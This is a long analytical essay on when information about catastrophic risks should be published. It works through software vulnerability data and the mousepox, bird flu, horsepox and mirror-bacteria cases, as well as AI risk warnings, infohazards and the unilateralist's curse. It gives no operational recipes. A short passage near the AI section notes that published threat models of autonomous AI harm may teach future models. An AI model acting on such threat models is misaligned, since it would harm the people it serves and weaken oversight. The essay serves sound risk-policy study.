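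The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Because only nine people completed the sequence, the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the completion rate.

The low completion rate in both groups is some evidence for Ouagrham-Gormley's view. All the participants could read whatever was on the internet, yet about 94% did not finish. But they were beginners working for a limited time, so the result is weak evidence of what a trained biologist could do. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since, so it does not establish how much later models would help.

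### Whether a remedy exists and how fast it spreads

Shevlane and Dafoe judge whether defenders could act on a warning by asking whether the weakness is superficial or part of how the system works, whether defenders can detect an attack, and whether the attack would overwhelm any defence. If a remedy exists, they ask who has to adopt it. A company can repair its own website centrally, but getting millions of people to change their locks takes much longer.

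By these standards, the case for publishing is unusually strong in software. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the repair to users over the internet. Attackers find many flaws on their own, so secrecy offers less protection. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against applying the lessons of software to fields where these conditions don't hold.

In 2003, a computer security researcher published a flaw in master-key systems, where one key opens every door in a building. The flaw let someone with an ordinary key work out the master key. The researcher wrote that no simple and completely effective countermeasure existed short of giving up the master key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but people in his field routinely publish flaws.

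Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case. In the 1960s, publishing how to enrich uranium would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone survive one, because bunker designers don't need to know how centrifuges work. Some viruses are easy to vaccinate against, but every attempt to develop a vaccine for others, such as HIV, has failed.

Shevlane and Dafoe placed AI closer to these cases than to software. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that habit. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls and put up with false alarms. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a published detector. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI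 cases.

That preliminary judgement compared only security effects, not the other benefits of open research. It also depends on what would happen without publication. If companies are about to sell a voice imitator anyway, publishing how it works may add little to the danger and would give banks more time to stop identifying customers by voice.

Publishing information about a threat can be justified even when no remedy exists, because publication may help people find one. Withholding details of botulinum toxin H, for example, limited who could work on an antitoxin. Sometimes the remedy is just to stop the work, which is why nobody needed a cure for mirror bacteria before warning scientists not to make them.

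Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel, whose work Shevlane and Dafoe summarise, studied when a government should publish information that terrorists might use, such as weaknesses in nuclear power plants. They concluded that the decision depends on how likely the terrorists are to know the information already, and on how well the government can use openness to find and fix new weaknesses. A government gains very little from outside help if it would not repair the weakness it published.

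### Evidence from software flaws

Most of the data on the effects of publication comes from software, because software has thousands of flaws and researchers can often date both the repairs and the attacks.

There is fairly good evidence that publicizing software flaws speeds their repair. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated that once a flaw was public, a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch for it at any given moment.

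The blog The Shape of Code (2016) plotted data from the same researchers for 2001 to 2003 and questioned the popular belief that publicity makes companies fix flaws faster. But a simple plot can mislead: if people tend to report the most serious flaws privately, and companies fix serious flaws first, companies will fix privately reported flaws faster even if publicity helps.

#### Attacks before and after publication

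The effect on attacks is harder to predict. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used a simple model of an attacker's incentives. In their model, an attack is worthwhile if:

C₀ < κ × [ρ × n × (1 − θ) − c]

C₀ is the cost of getting a program that exploits the flaw. The attacker can launch κ attacks at a cost of c each, and a successful attack is worth ρ. n is the share of systems with the flaw, and θ is the share of those with a patch installed.

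Publication lowers the cost of the attacker's program, which encourages attacks. It also prompts users to take precautions, which lowers n and discourages attacks. A patch raises θ, but it also lowers C₀ because attackers can study it to find the flaw. Theory alone cannot determine which effect is larger.

The researchers used 14 honeypots, computers with no real users, set up to attract attackers. They recorded attempts to exploit 328 flaws during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Some flaws were still secret, some were public but had no patch, and others already had a patch. The researchers first compared how the number of attacks on each group changed from one period to the next, then used a regression that allowed for differences between flaws.

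| Method | Effect of publishing a secret flaw | Effect of patching a public flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison, as published | +0.74 | −0.48 |
| Simple comparison, with one sign corrected | +0.25 | about 0 |
| Regression | +0.11 | +0.17 |

The figures are attacks per computer per day. The second row corrects what looks like a sign error in the paper. Attacks on public flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 between the third and fourth periods, but the calculation treats this as a rise of 1.96. The correction removes two thirds of the apparent harm from publication and all of the apparent benefit of patching.

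A further analysis by Arora and colleagues allowed for the time since publication and patching. It suggested that patching a public flaw immediately prevents about 31 attacks a day on each computer. That is hard to believe, since none of the three groups averaged one attack a day per flaw. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few busy weeks could have strongly affected every estimate. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation. The study suggests that publication increases attacks, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

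It also found that when a flaw became public without a patch, the first attack came after 40 days on average, compared with only 16 when a patch came out at the same time. The researchers took this as a sign that attackers learn from patches, though the patched flaws may also have been easier to exploit. How many users are protected before the first attack depends on how fast the patch spreads. If 5% of the remaining users installed it each day, 44% of users would still be exposed after 16 days, compared with fewer than 3% if 20% did.

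*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares full disclosure of a flaw with limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks begin sooner, spread faster, and reach more of the target systems. A course summary from Temple University, apparently of the same research, adds that the attacks also stopped sooner and that their total number did not change.

A software company might accept that exchange because it can recover from an early attack and would rather the danger end sooner. For an existential risk, the early period is the dangerous one because defenders may still be preparing.

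### The mousepox paper of 2001

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice reported that they had made an altered mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox. People worried that someone could use the finding to make a form of smallpox that vaccines would not stop.

The Australian government decided that publishing was safer. According to Lewis and colleagues, much of its concern was that another laboratory might alter a contagious virus in the same way without realising how dangerous the result could be. Others thought information about making smallpox worse could only endanger society. Two scientists from the same institution argued that nobody should have attempted the work because the result was predictable. Some experts later thanked the researchers for showing that a vaccine alone might not be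 enough, which they said had encouraged work on drugs.

The accident argument fits Swire's conditions for publication well. Nobody had a list of every laboratory that might make the same mistake, or the authority to stop them all. But a short warning that such changes could defeat a vaccine might have alerted those laboratories almost as well as a full paper.

If specialists could have predicted the result, a sophisticated misuser learned very little from the paper. A less skilled one may have learned more, but would also have needed smallpox, which only two laboratories officially hold. In 2001, most misusers were probably held back more by practical obstacles like this than by a lack of knowledge, but those obstacles could weaken as biotechnology advances.

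There was no quick remedy for a vaccine-resistant smallpox. American regulators approved the first drug for smallpox in 2018, seventeen years after the paper came out. The paper deserves little credit for the drug, because the terrorist attacks later in 2001 led the United States to spend far more on smallpox defences anyway. Lewis and colleagues think publishing needed a stronger justification than usual, because the worst outcome would have threatened civilisation.

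Nobody is known to have misused the paper, but it did influence policy. A US National Research Council committee discussed it in a 2003 report that recommended an expert board to advise on biological research with possible harmful uses. The government created such a board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which later dealt with the next big dispute.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

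H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it does. Lewis and colleagues cite 454 deaths among 860 laboratory-confirmed cases from 2003 onwards, which is about 53% (they give 58%). The true rate may be lower, since people with mild infections are less likely to get tested. The virus had not evolved to spread reliably from person to person.

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a form of H5N1 that could spread between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion by a different method. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

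Supporters of publication wanted the people who monitor bird flu to know which genetic changes to look for. The changes in Fouchier's virus already existed in natural strains, though not all together, so supporters feared a strain with all of them might evolve naturally. Opponents thought the researchers were creating a danger rather than studying one, and that the details would make it much easier for a malicious person to produce a harmful virus. Many thought nobody should have done the work.

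In December 2011 the advisory board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details. Influenza researchers announced a voluntary pause in such work the following month. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board reversed its position after seeing revised papers, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both papers came out in full by the end of June.

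This was close to Swire's information-sharing case, because the details could help both people who might misuse them and the laboratories that watch for new strains. The board's first recommendation would have suited that case if officials could have passed the details to the right laboratories, but they found no workable way to do this. By then the news had also spread worldwide, so withholding the details drew attention to them.

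Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the bad actors. Secrecy hinders people who would misuse the research, but it also hinders anyone trying to stop a natural pandemic. Which matters more depends on how likely natural and deliberate pandemics are, and how much the papers change those likelihoods. Only a deliberate pandemic would need someone who wanted to cause it and had the skill to do so.

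For surveillance to benefit from the papers, somebody had to sample the right birds, test the samples quickly, recognise the changes and act before the virus spread. The papers helped only with recognising the changes, so they could not have helped much in countries that tested few birds or tested them late. A remedy would also have had to reach people quickly, and making enough flu vaccine for the world takes many months.

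The researchers ended their pause in early 2013, after about a year. The US government began reviewing risky proposals before funding them, and it paused funding for some of this work from 2014 to 2017. No one is known to have used the papers to cause harm or to stop a pandemic. Both were always unlikely in any given decade, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence for or against publishing.

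## Whether general warnings are safer than technical details

The American advisory board that reviewed the bird flu papers at first wanted to publish the general conclusions but withhold the details. Turchin's proposal to discuss strategy openly but withhold technical knowledge would apply much the same rule to all research on existential risk.

### Turchin's argument

His case rests on four premises:

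- Defenders need a complete list of dangers.
- A misuser needs technical knowledge of only one.
- A list without technical knowledge gives misusers little.
- Defenders can complete the list and compare its entries only in public.

Turchin also thought the need for a list was growing. New technologies make the future harder to predict, which leaves people less time to prepare, so he wanted them to see the whole picture early.

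One of his examples of a strategic idea is that somebody might deflect an asteroid towards the Earth, the danger Sagan and Ostro warned about. The example suits his argument well because a reader without a space programme can do nothing with the idea, and a government that has one could easily think of it.

The argument fits biotechnology less well. Turchin thought misusers would learn little from a list of dangers in that field because so much technical knowledge is already public. But in that case, misusers lack an idea of which part to use, and they might get it from the list.

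### Lewis's objections

Gregory Lewis doubted that anyone could clearly separate dangerous technical information from general ideas that are safe to publicise. He argued that in some cases, seeing how something could be misused in principle is much harder than actually misusing it, so most of the danger lies in the general idea. His argument is an objection to the premise that a list without technical knowledge is of little use to people who would misuse it.

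A general idea can be hazardous even without technical details. A driver who learns that she can leave a car park on someone else's ticket needs no further instruction. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes in its explainer, Bostrom says that the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance that "a suitably prepared developer requires". Much depends on how prepared the developer is. Physicists in several countries had the idea by 1939, but only the United States built a bomb during the war.

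Suppose someone who wants to misuse research has to think of an idea and then work out the details. The chances below are invented, and the last column assumes someone publishes the details without mentioning the harmful use.

| | Nothing published | Idea published | Details published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual idea (1%), easy details (20%) | 0.2% | 20% | 1% |
| Obvious idea (80%), hard details (0.1%) | 0.08% | 0.1% | 80% |

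Publishing a step multiplies a misuser's chance of success by one divided by their chance of managing that step alone. Success becomes 100 times as likely if the step is an unusual idea they had a 1% chance of thinking of, but only 1.25 times as likely if it is an obvious idea they had an 80% chance of thinking of. Publishing hard technical details that they had a 0.1% chance of working out makes success 1,000 times as likely.

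Turchin's rule works for the second row and fails badly for the first. A better rule would be to withhold whichever step misusers would find hardest, whether it is general or technical. This is difficult to apply because, as eukaryote warned, it is hard to tell which ideas are obvious to other people.

Lewis also worried that pointing at a neglected area invites people to search it. His rule of thumb was to avoid publishing anything new and potentially dangerous. He explicitly applied this rule to posts in which someone says that nobody seems to be talking about a technology and explains why it could be misused, even without a worked example.

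Another objection is that a list can help misusers even when it doesn't contain the dangerous idea. If one of 50 fields contains something dangerous, a person searching them in random order would search about 25 on average to find it. A warning that names the field saves both defenders and misusers that work.

The entries on a list of risks aren't equally useful, which creates an awkward problem for Turchin. Nobody learns anything new if the list includes nuclear war. Defenders most need the entries on dangers they have overlooked, but misusers also learn the most from those entries.

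#### Whether defenders need a public list

Lewis agreed that some people need to know about a danger, but doubted that they need to learn about it in public. In biology, he wrote, the people who set strategy for a given risk are usually few and known. They include particular academics and parts of the government, and someone can contact them directly. A scientist doing risky work may need to hear about its dangers, but explaining them in a journal adds little benefit and much more hazard.

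Lewis argued that most people choosing which cause to work on can compare risks using fairly harmless information, and that the few who need more, such as someone distributing a large budget, can get it privately. He also thought that public discussion could do harm by being alarmist or by spoiling relations with scientists. His cautionary examples included genetically modified crops and AI safety.

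His description of his own work gives some reason to doubt that defenders need a complete list of possible attacks. He tries to ask how disease surveillance is likely to improve and which improvements would help against severe events, and he avoids imagining the worst possible attack. Researchers can make progress on those questions without such a list, but someone still has to know roughly what the surveillance is meant to detect, or nobody will notice what it misses.

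Lewis's account understates the drawbacks of private discussion. Another commenter wanted to develop small, independent systems for electricity, water and food, partly as protection against disasters, and asked how he could build broad support without mentioning the disasters. He needed to persuade more people than the few officials he might have been able to brief privately.

Secrecy also makes claims hard to check. Turchin wrote that biological risks might exterminate humanity before superintelligent AI arrives, and added that proving this could require hazardous information. A reader pointed out that people could defend almost any claim this way. Turchin replied that the evidence was in an article that he and several biologists had judged safe, and offered to send a draft. That was a reasonable answer, but only readers who ask for the draft can check the evidence.

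Lewis's objections narrow Turchin's argument but don't refute it. Open discussion of strategy still favours defenders when the dangers are already familiar, or when misusers have the idea but can't carry it out and defenders could use the attention. If nobody can tell who the defenders will be, a private warning may not reach them. For a danger that is both new and fairly easy to cause, Lewis seems clearly right that private disclosure should come first.

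### Warnings that inspired weapons programmes

Lewis and colleagues give two historical cases in which concern about biological weapons apparently made someone want them. They describe both in one sentence and cite one source for each, so the cases warrant some caution.

In 1925, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to ban the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. According to Lewis and colleagues, Japan took the ban as a sign that Western powers considered biological weapons useful, and this inspired the programme it developed and used in the Second World War. They cite a 2017 survey of biological weapons programmes by the historian Seth Carus. In the usual version of the story, Shirō Ishii, the army doctor who led the programme, argued that nobody would bother to ban a weapon that did not work.

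If this is right, it is a counterexample to Turchin, because a ban on using weapons contains no instructions for making them. But Ishii wanted a programme and had good reason to use any argument that would persuade his superiors, so the ban may have helped him argue for the programme without being the reason he wanted it. An army that invaded Manchuria in 1931 also had other reasons to want new weapons. Judging the Geneva agreement as a disclosure would also require counting any attacks it prevented, which nobody can do with confidence.

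The evidence about al-Qaeda is more direct. Lewis and colleagues say that American concern over bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own programme, and cite a 2002 *New Yorker* profile of Ayman al-Zawahiri, then the group's deputy leader. After the Taliban fell, a journalist found an April 1999 memo by Zawahiri on an al-Qaeda computer in Kabul. In it, he wrote that the group had become aware of these weapons only when its enemies kept expressing concern that they were simple to make.

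*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, explains the same programme differently. It says that the programme began in 2001 and that reading Western scientific publications gave Zawahiri both the motivation and the methods. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and 2001 looks too late if the memo is from 1999. The two explanations are compatible, since public worry could have given Zawahiri the idea and the scientific literature could then have suggested how to pursue it.

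On that reading, withholding the technical publications would have reduced al-Qaeda's ability but not its interest, which a quieter public debate might have prevented. Neither the publications nor the debate mattered much, because the group never managed to carry out its plan. That fits Ouagrham-Gormley's view that such programmes usually fail for lack of skill.

The memo also suggests that the wording of a warning matters. The claim that the weapons were simple to make caught Zawahiri's attention, and American officials had been making similar claims for years. In 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television to show how small a quantity of a biological weapon could threaten a city. Nothing shows that Zawahiri saw the broadcast, but a warning meant to raise money for defences also advertised the weapon. An official could ask for better hospital laboratories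 without saying how easy an attack would be.

A general warning can lead defenders to build the weapon themselves. In 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to warn him that Germany might develop an atomic bomb. The United States went on to build one, and Germany never came close. The letter was only partly responsible, since the American effort grew slowly until British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was practical. But the initial motive was fear that someone else would build a bomb first, and a general warning was enough to create that fear.

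These cases show that concern can inspire misuse. They don't show how often it does, because a group that acts on a warning may leave memos and laboratories behind, while someone who reads a warning and loses interest leaves no record.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

The warning about mirror bacteria in December 2024 was close to what Turchin had recommended. Many biological molecules can take two mirror-image forms. Life on Earth mostly uses one, and a mirror bacterium would use the other. Nobody has made such a bacterium. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, that it should not be made unless new evidence showed that the danger was much smaller than it appeared. They also wanted funders to refuse to support the work.

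Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. Two of the 38 authors explained in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria might therefore resist many of the body's defences. They thought people could build such organisms within 10 to 30 years.

#### Why publication made sense

The authors hoped to involve scientists, policymakers and many others in deciding how to understand and reduce the risk, according to *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024), a press release from JCVI, the research institute of Craig Venter, one of the signatories. The press release also mentioned that scientists had already begun early work towards mirror bacteria.

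That early work made a purely private warning harder. Letters could go to every known laboratory, but not to the people who would enter the field over the next 30 years, because nobody in 2024 could have named them. Lewis's short list of relevant people works much better for a danger that exists now.

The long delay also made publication less hazardous. Someone who read the article in 2024 and wanted to misuse it could not yet do so, while funders and governments could start responding immediately. In the game with two sites and one guard, this is like revealing which site is weak years before anyone can attack it. Some hazard remains, because a sufficiently patient state could start work, and the published idea will still be available when the technology arrives.

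The idea was not new either. *Wired* ran an article in 2010 about how mirror cells might transform science or kill everyone. By Turchin's reasoning, the authors were adding little to what was public, while Lewis's reasoning implies that they were using the authority of two Nobel laureates to draw attention to something most potential misusers had never noticed.

The strongest argument for publishing is probably that mirror bacteria make a poor weapon for almost anyone. A state wants a weapon that harms its enemies and spares its own people, but mirror bacteria might be impossible to control. The warning therefore made the technology look worse to most of the people who might want it. Zawahiri's enemies had done the opposite by describing a weapon that was cheap, powerful and aimed at others. The exception is a small group that wanted everyone dead, since the article would make the technology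 more appealing to them.

#### The technical report

Alongside the article's general warning, the authors published a long technical report on the feasibility and risks of mirror bacteria. Turchin's rule seems to allow the article but at least raise doubts about the report.

The warning probably could not have succeeded without technical details. Biologists had reason to doubt a claim that a harmless-sounding research goal might threaten most complex life, especially one that asked colleagues to give up their work. Immunologists and ecologists needed the reasoning to check the claim. A general warning with no technical support would have been safer but much easier to ignore.

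An assessment of feasibility also falls short of a set of instructions, which nobody could have written in 2024 because nobody knew how to do it. The assessment may still help someone intent on misuse by identifying which obstacles remain. So a researcher deciding what to release has to ask whether a given detail helps readers judge the danger more than it helps them create it, not just whether the document is technical.

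Publication also gave outsiders a concrete example of a biosecurity risk. In a forum discussion of *Technical report on mirror bacteria*, a commenter complained that secrecy in the field, though probably justified, had made it hard for outsiders to judge how serious the risks were or feel any urgency about solutions. The commenter thought that even people more worried about other dangers they couldn't discuss could use mirror bacteria to argue about rules for funding and publishing risky research. A single well-chosen example may therefore bring part of the benefit of Turchin's list without revealing the rest of it.

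#### What happened afterwards

The researchers planned meetings, including in Manchester and Singapore, where others could examine their findings and discuss what to do. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror life. By that October, RAND's biosecurity researchers had listed mirror life among the emerging subjects for which they needed broader disclosure rules than the American government's. But the UNESCO committee cannot force laboratories to follow its recommendation, and in January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* complained that countries still had no agreed plan for dealing with the danger.

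Much of the disagreement since the warning has been about the point at which research should stop. Chemists value individual mirror-image molecules because the body breaks them down slowly, which could make them useful as drugs. Some of this chemistry might also make a mirror organism easier to build. Funders who forbid only the final step may leave little time to react once somebody is close to building one, but forbidding early steps may block useful medicines to prevent something decades away. People who think a working mirror organism is unlikely ever to be built will find even a modest restriction excessive.

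It is too early to know whether the warning reduced the risk. People who had wanted to build mirror bacteria decided not to, but they changed their minds before the article came out. Their decision is therefore evidence for the value of private discussion among experts, which Lewis recommended. The info-benefit of publication itself would come from persuading other laboratories to avoid the work, funders to turn down proposals and governments to make rules. Few of those effects would be visible after less than two years, and a laboratory that dropped a plan would have no reason to announce it.

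The case therefore supports discussing a risk privately before warning the public. Researchers in synthetic biology, immunology, ecology and plant disease tested the argument on one another before making it public. If their private discussions had revealed an easy way to make the organism, they could still have kept quiet.

### Public warnings about AI

Turchin defended open discussion using the example of AI. He conceded that talking about superintelligent AI might advertise it as a means of global domination, but he thought a world without the discussion would probably be worse. In that world, he argued, Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings about superintelligence, which began in the early 2000s, would have reached nobody. There would have been little research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and so little chance of a beneficial outcome.

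Yudkowsky's warnings brought people into alignment research, but they may also have brought people into building AI. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested many people in artificial general intelligence, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. One tweet is limited evidence, and Altman may have been teasing a critic. But OpenAI had already given worry about AI as a reason to develop it, as others had with the atomic bomb. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the forefront of AI capabilities to influence how the technology affected society, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

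How much Yudkowsky's warnings mattered depends on what would have happened without them. Large technology companies, most of them seeking profits, began investing heavily in AI after 2012, when neural networks became much better at recognising images. They would probably have built powerful systems eventually without the warnings. They would also have needed some alignment research, if only because customers want products that follow instructions. The warnings may have brought both forward by some years and changed who led the work. Turchin's claim that hardly any alignment research would ever have happened without them now looks too strong, and so does the claim that they are to blame for the AI industry.

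Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, suspects that the harm was larger, though she says she is not sure. She reasons that some people who hear that AI is powerful become cautious, while others decide to build it. She adds that one sufficiently capable builder is enough to kill everyone, and the cautious people would struggle to stop them all. This reverses Turchin's argument, because having to deal with every danger makes the defenders' task harder. Leake's argument is less persuasive while the most capable systems require enormous spending, because governments can find the few organisations that can afford it.

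#### Vague and accurate warnings

The writer Thane Ruthenis differed from Turchin on which information is safe to share. Ruthenis (2022), in *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, uses "exfohazard" for information that leads to bad outcomes if much of society knows it. Ruthenis first supposes that researchers have solved alignment and can give a superintelligent AI any goal. Whoever controls it could then impose their values on everyone forever, and Ruthenis thinks that most governments and most members of the public would choose so badly that extinction would be preferable.

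Ruthenis therefore wanted to tell the public that more capable AI will lead to bad outcomes, without explaining in detail why. Such a warning could still slow development. On this view, people should not learn enough to ask whose preferences an AI will follow and wonder whether it could be their own. The warnings "this will go badly for everyone" and "whoever owns this will rule" both lack technical detail, so they fall on the same side of Turchin's distinction. But Ruthenis is probably right that they could have different effects, because the first puts people off and the second attracts them.

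A serious weakness of the proposal is that Ruthenis wanted a small, philosophically minded group, probably from the same online community, to make the decision instead. Ruthenis admitted that this felt like being a supervillain, and one reader objected that people have evolved to believe sincerely that they would not abuse power, until they have it. The public would also have good reason to distrust a warning once it learned that the people issuing it had deliberately withheld their reasoning. In any case, the idea that AI could bring great power is now too widespread to contain by staying silent.

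In December 2023 Ruthenis suggested a rule for alignment researchers, who disagree widely about where the danger lies. If a colleague shares an idea she considers dangerous to spread, the listener should keep it private even if he thinks it is nonsense, unless he already knew it or later finds it independently. The idea may look harmless to him only because he has the wrong theory of the risk.

Published warnings about AI can also reach AI systems. *Consider keeping your threat models private* points out that anything people post about a new kind of harm from autonomous AI is likely to end up in the training data of future models. It considers sharing such ideas only with people well placed to act on them, though researchers outside the leading groups would then know less about the risks those groups take most seriously. Turchin had already noticed that people discussing AI safety ignore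 this problem because they assume a superintelligence would think of everything itself. Even if it would, weaker systems might learn something from the discussion.

#### Whether the warnings reached people who could act

In March 2023, Elon Musk and other technology executives joined a public call for a moratorium on training more powerful language models. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions, complains in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that none of these executives observed the moratorium. Musk announced his own AI company that July. AlgorithmWatch suspects that the call was meant to distract lawmakers from existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and to present the companies as the only ones able to control the technology.

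The broken promise is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks. A company can sincerely want everyone to pause and still refuse to pause alone, because it would fall behind without stopping its rivals. And many of the people who warned about AI had nothing to sell. But AlgorithmWatch points out that politicians have limited time, so a warning that helps them prepare for one danger can take their attention from another.

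Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes work that concern about AI has encouraged, including efforts to build kill switches and a RAND report with nine ways to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. It also reports that shareholders and investors are pressing the leading companies to build quickly, and that plans to sell shares to the public could increase the pressure. The biologists who gave up mirror bacteria lost a research project, whereas an AI company that stopped would risk losing its investors. Warning its managers again is therefore unlikely to help much unless someone also changes what they would lose by stopping.

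## Who should decide on disclosure, and how much to release

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria tested their argument on one another before they went public. Any one of them could have published alone, and the others could not have undone the release. When several people have the same dangerous finding and each decides alone whether to publish, the person most in favour of publishing decides for all of them.

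### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their invented examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Publishing might help people develop defences, but it might also help someone make a weapon. Most of the group think the risk is too great, but one scientist disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become public.

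Everyone in the example wants to do good, and the harm comes from an honest mistake. Suppose that releasing some information has a true value *V*, which is negative if the release would do harm. Each of *N* people estimates *V* with some random error, and releases the information if her estimate is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is smaller than *x*, the probability that at least one person releases it is:

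P = 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors in people's estimates of a release's value follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. If releasing the information would do one unit of harm, a person releases it only if she is too optimistic by more than one unit, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person releases it is about 50% in a group of four and about 82% in a group of ten. Nobody in the model is biased towards publishing, and the average of ten estimates would usually be close to the truth. But the most optimistic person determines whether the information is released, and the highest estimate tends to rise as the group grows.

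This is a problem for anyone using Turchin's formula. A researcher who calculates that the info-benefit of a paper exceeds its info-hazard has only her own estimate. If nine colleagues have had the same result for a year without publishing it, some of them may have done the calculation and got a negative answer. (They may also just have been busy.)

Sometimes the people keeping a secret don't know who else could reveal it. In the 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy.

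Journals can create the same problem. In 2016 the virologist David Evans told a World Health Organization meeting that his team had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox that does not make people ill. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), two leading journals rejected the paper before a third published it in January 2018. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist out of 100 pursues work that should be left alone.

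The rejections are weak evidence that the first two journals thought the paper was dangerous, since leading journals turn down most of what they receive. Even a refusal on safety grounds achieves little if the authors can submit the paper to another journal. If three journals each have a 16% chance of wrongly accepting a harmful paper, the chance that at least one accepts it is about 40%. The third journal could decide only whether to release the details, because the news that the work had succeeded was already public.

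#### When anyone can say no

The curse works in reverse if everyone has to agree. Suppose a release would do one unit of good, and each of ten people can veto it. The chance that at least one of them wrongly objects is again about 82%. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to free the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but he has to stay because one giantess refuses.

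A warning about a catastrophe can fail in the same way if every author, funder and government department must approve it. The table uses the same bell curve to compare five ways a group of five people could decide.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial release does not |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can release | 58% | 0.01% |
| One person decides for the group | 16% | 16% |
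| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| The group averages its estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

Averaging people's estimates works best because it uses the most information, but they have to share those estimates honestly. A majority vote does nearly as well and needs only a yes or no from each person. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that even letting one arbitrary member decide, such as the tallest, removes the bias towards release, though the group then depends on that person's judgment.

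If a wrongful release would be much worse than a wrongful silence, the group could require more than a majority. If release needed four votes out of five, the group would approve a harmful release only 0.3% of the time, but would block a beneficial one 18% of the time. The stricter rule is worth adopting if harmful releases matter a little over five times as much as beneficial ones, counting both how common they are and how much is at stake. They may well matter that much when a finding could help someone end civilisation, but they may not when the information is a warning about a danger that is already growing.

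All these figures depend on people making their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same faulty study, a vote is little better than asking one of them.

#### Correcting for the curse without a meeting

Sometimes people can't vote on whether to release information because they don't know who the others are, or because discussing it would spread it. Each person can still adjust their own standard for release. A sensible bidder at an auction offers less than she thinks an item is worth, because if she wins, everyone else valued it less. Similarly, a researcher can ask what a release would be worth if she were the most optimistic person able to make it.

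Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires if the true values of possible initiatives cluster around zero and vary about as much as people's errors. Two people should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54 units, and four people only if it is above 1. With four people, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that someone releases information that does one unit of harm from about 50% to 9%, but leaves a 6% chance that nobody releases information that does one unit of good. To set the threshold, each person has to know roughly how many others could act, which is often the hardest part.

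Most people will not do this calculation, so Bostrom and colleagues also propose a moral rule, the principle of conformity. Under this principle, someone who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to offset the unilateralist's curse. She can do this without changing her mind about whether the release is a good idea, by following existing laws and customs, calling a vote, or publishing only if she thinks a majority of those able to publish would agree.

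American microbiologists set a precedent in 1974, when they agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

Following national law is less useful when the danger is international, because the most optimistic country can give permission for everyone. Deciding who votes is also awkward. If only people able to release the information can vote, the group leaves out those who saw the danger early and never developed the ability, along with everyone else the release would affect. A member who intends to publish regardless of the result can also influence the others without accepting any limit on herself.

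#### The case for acting alone

Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether their principle would have improved history. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to those documents presumably thought nobody should leak them, so if Ellsberg had followed the result of an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet.

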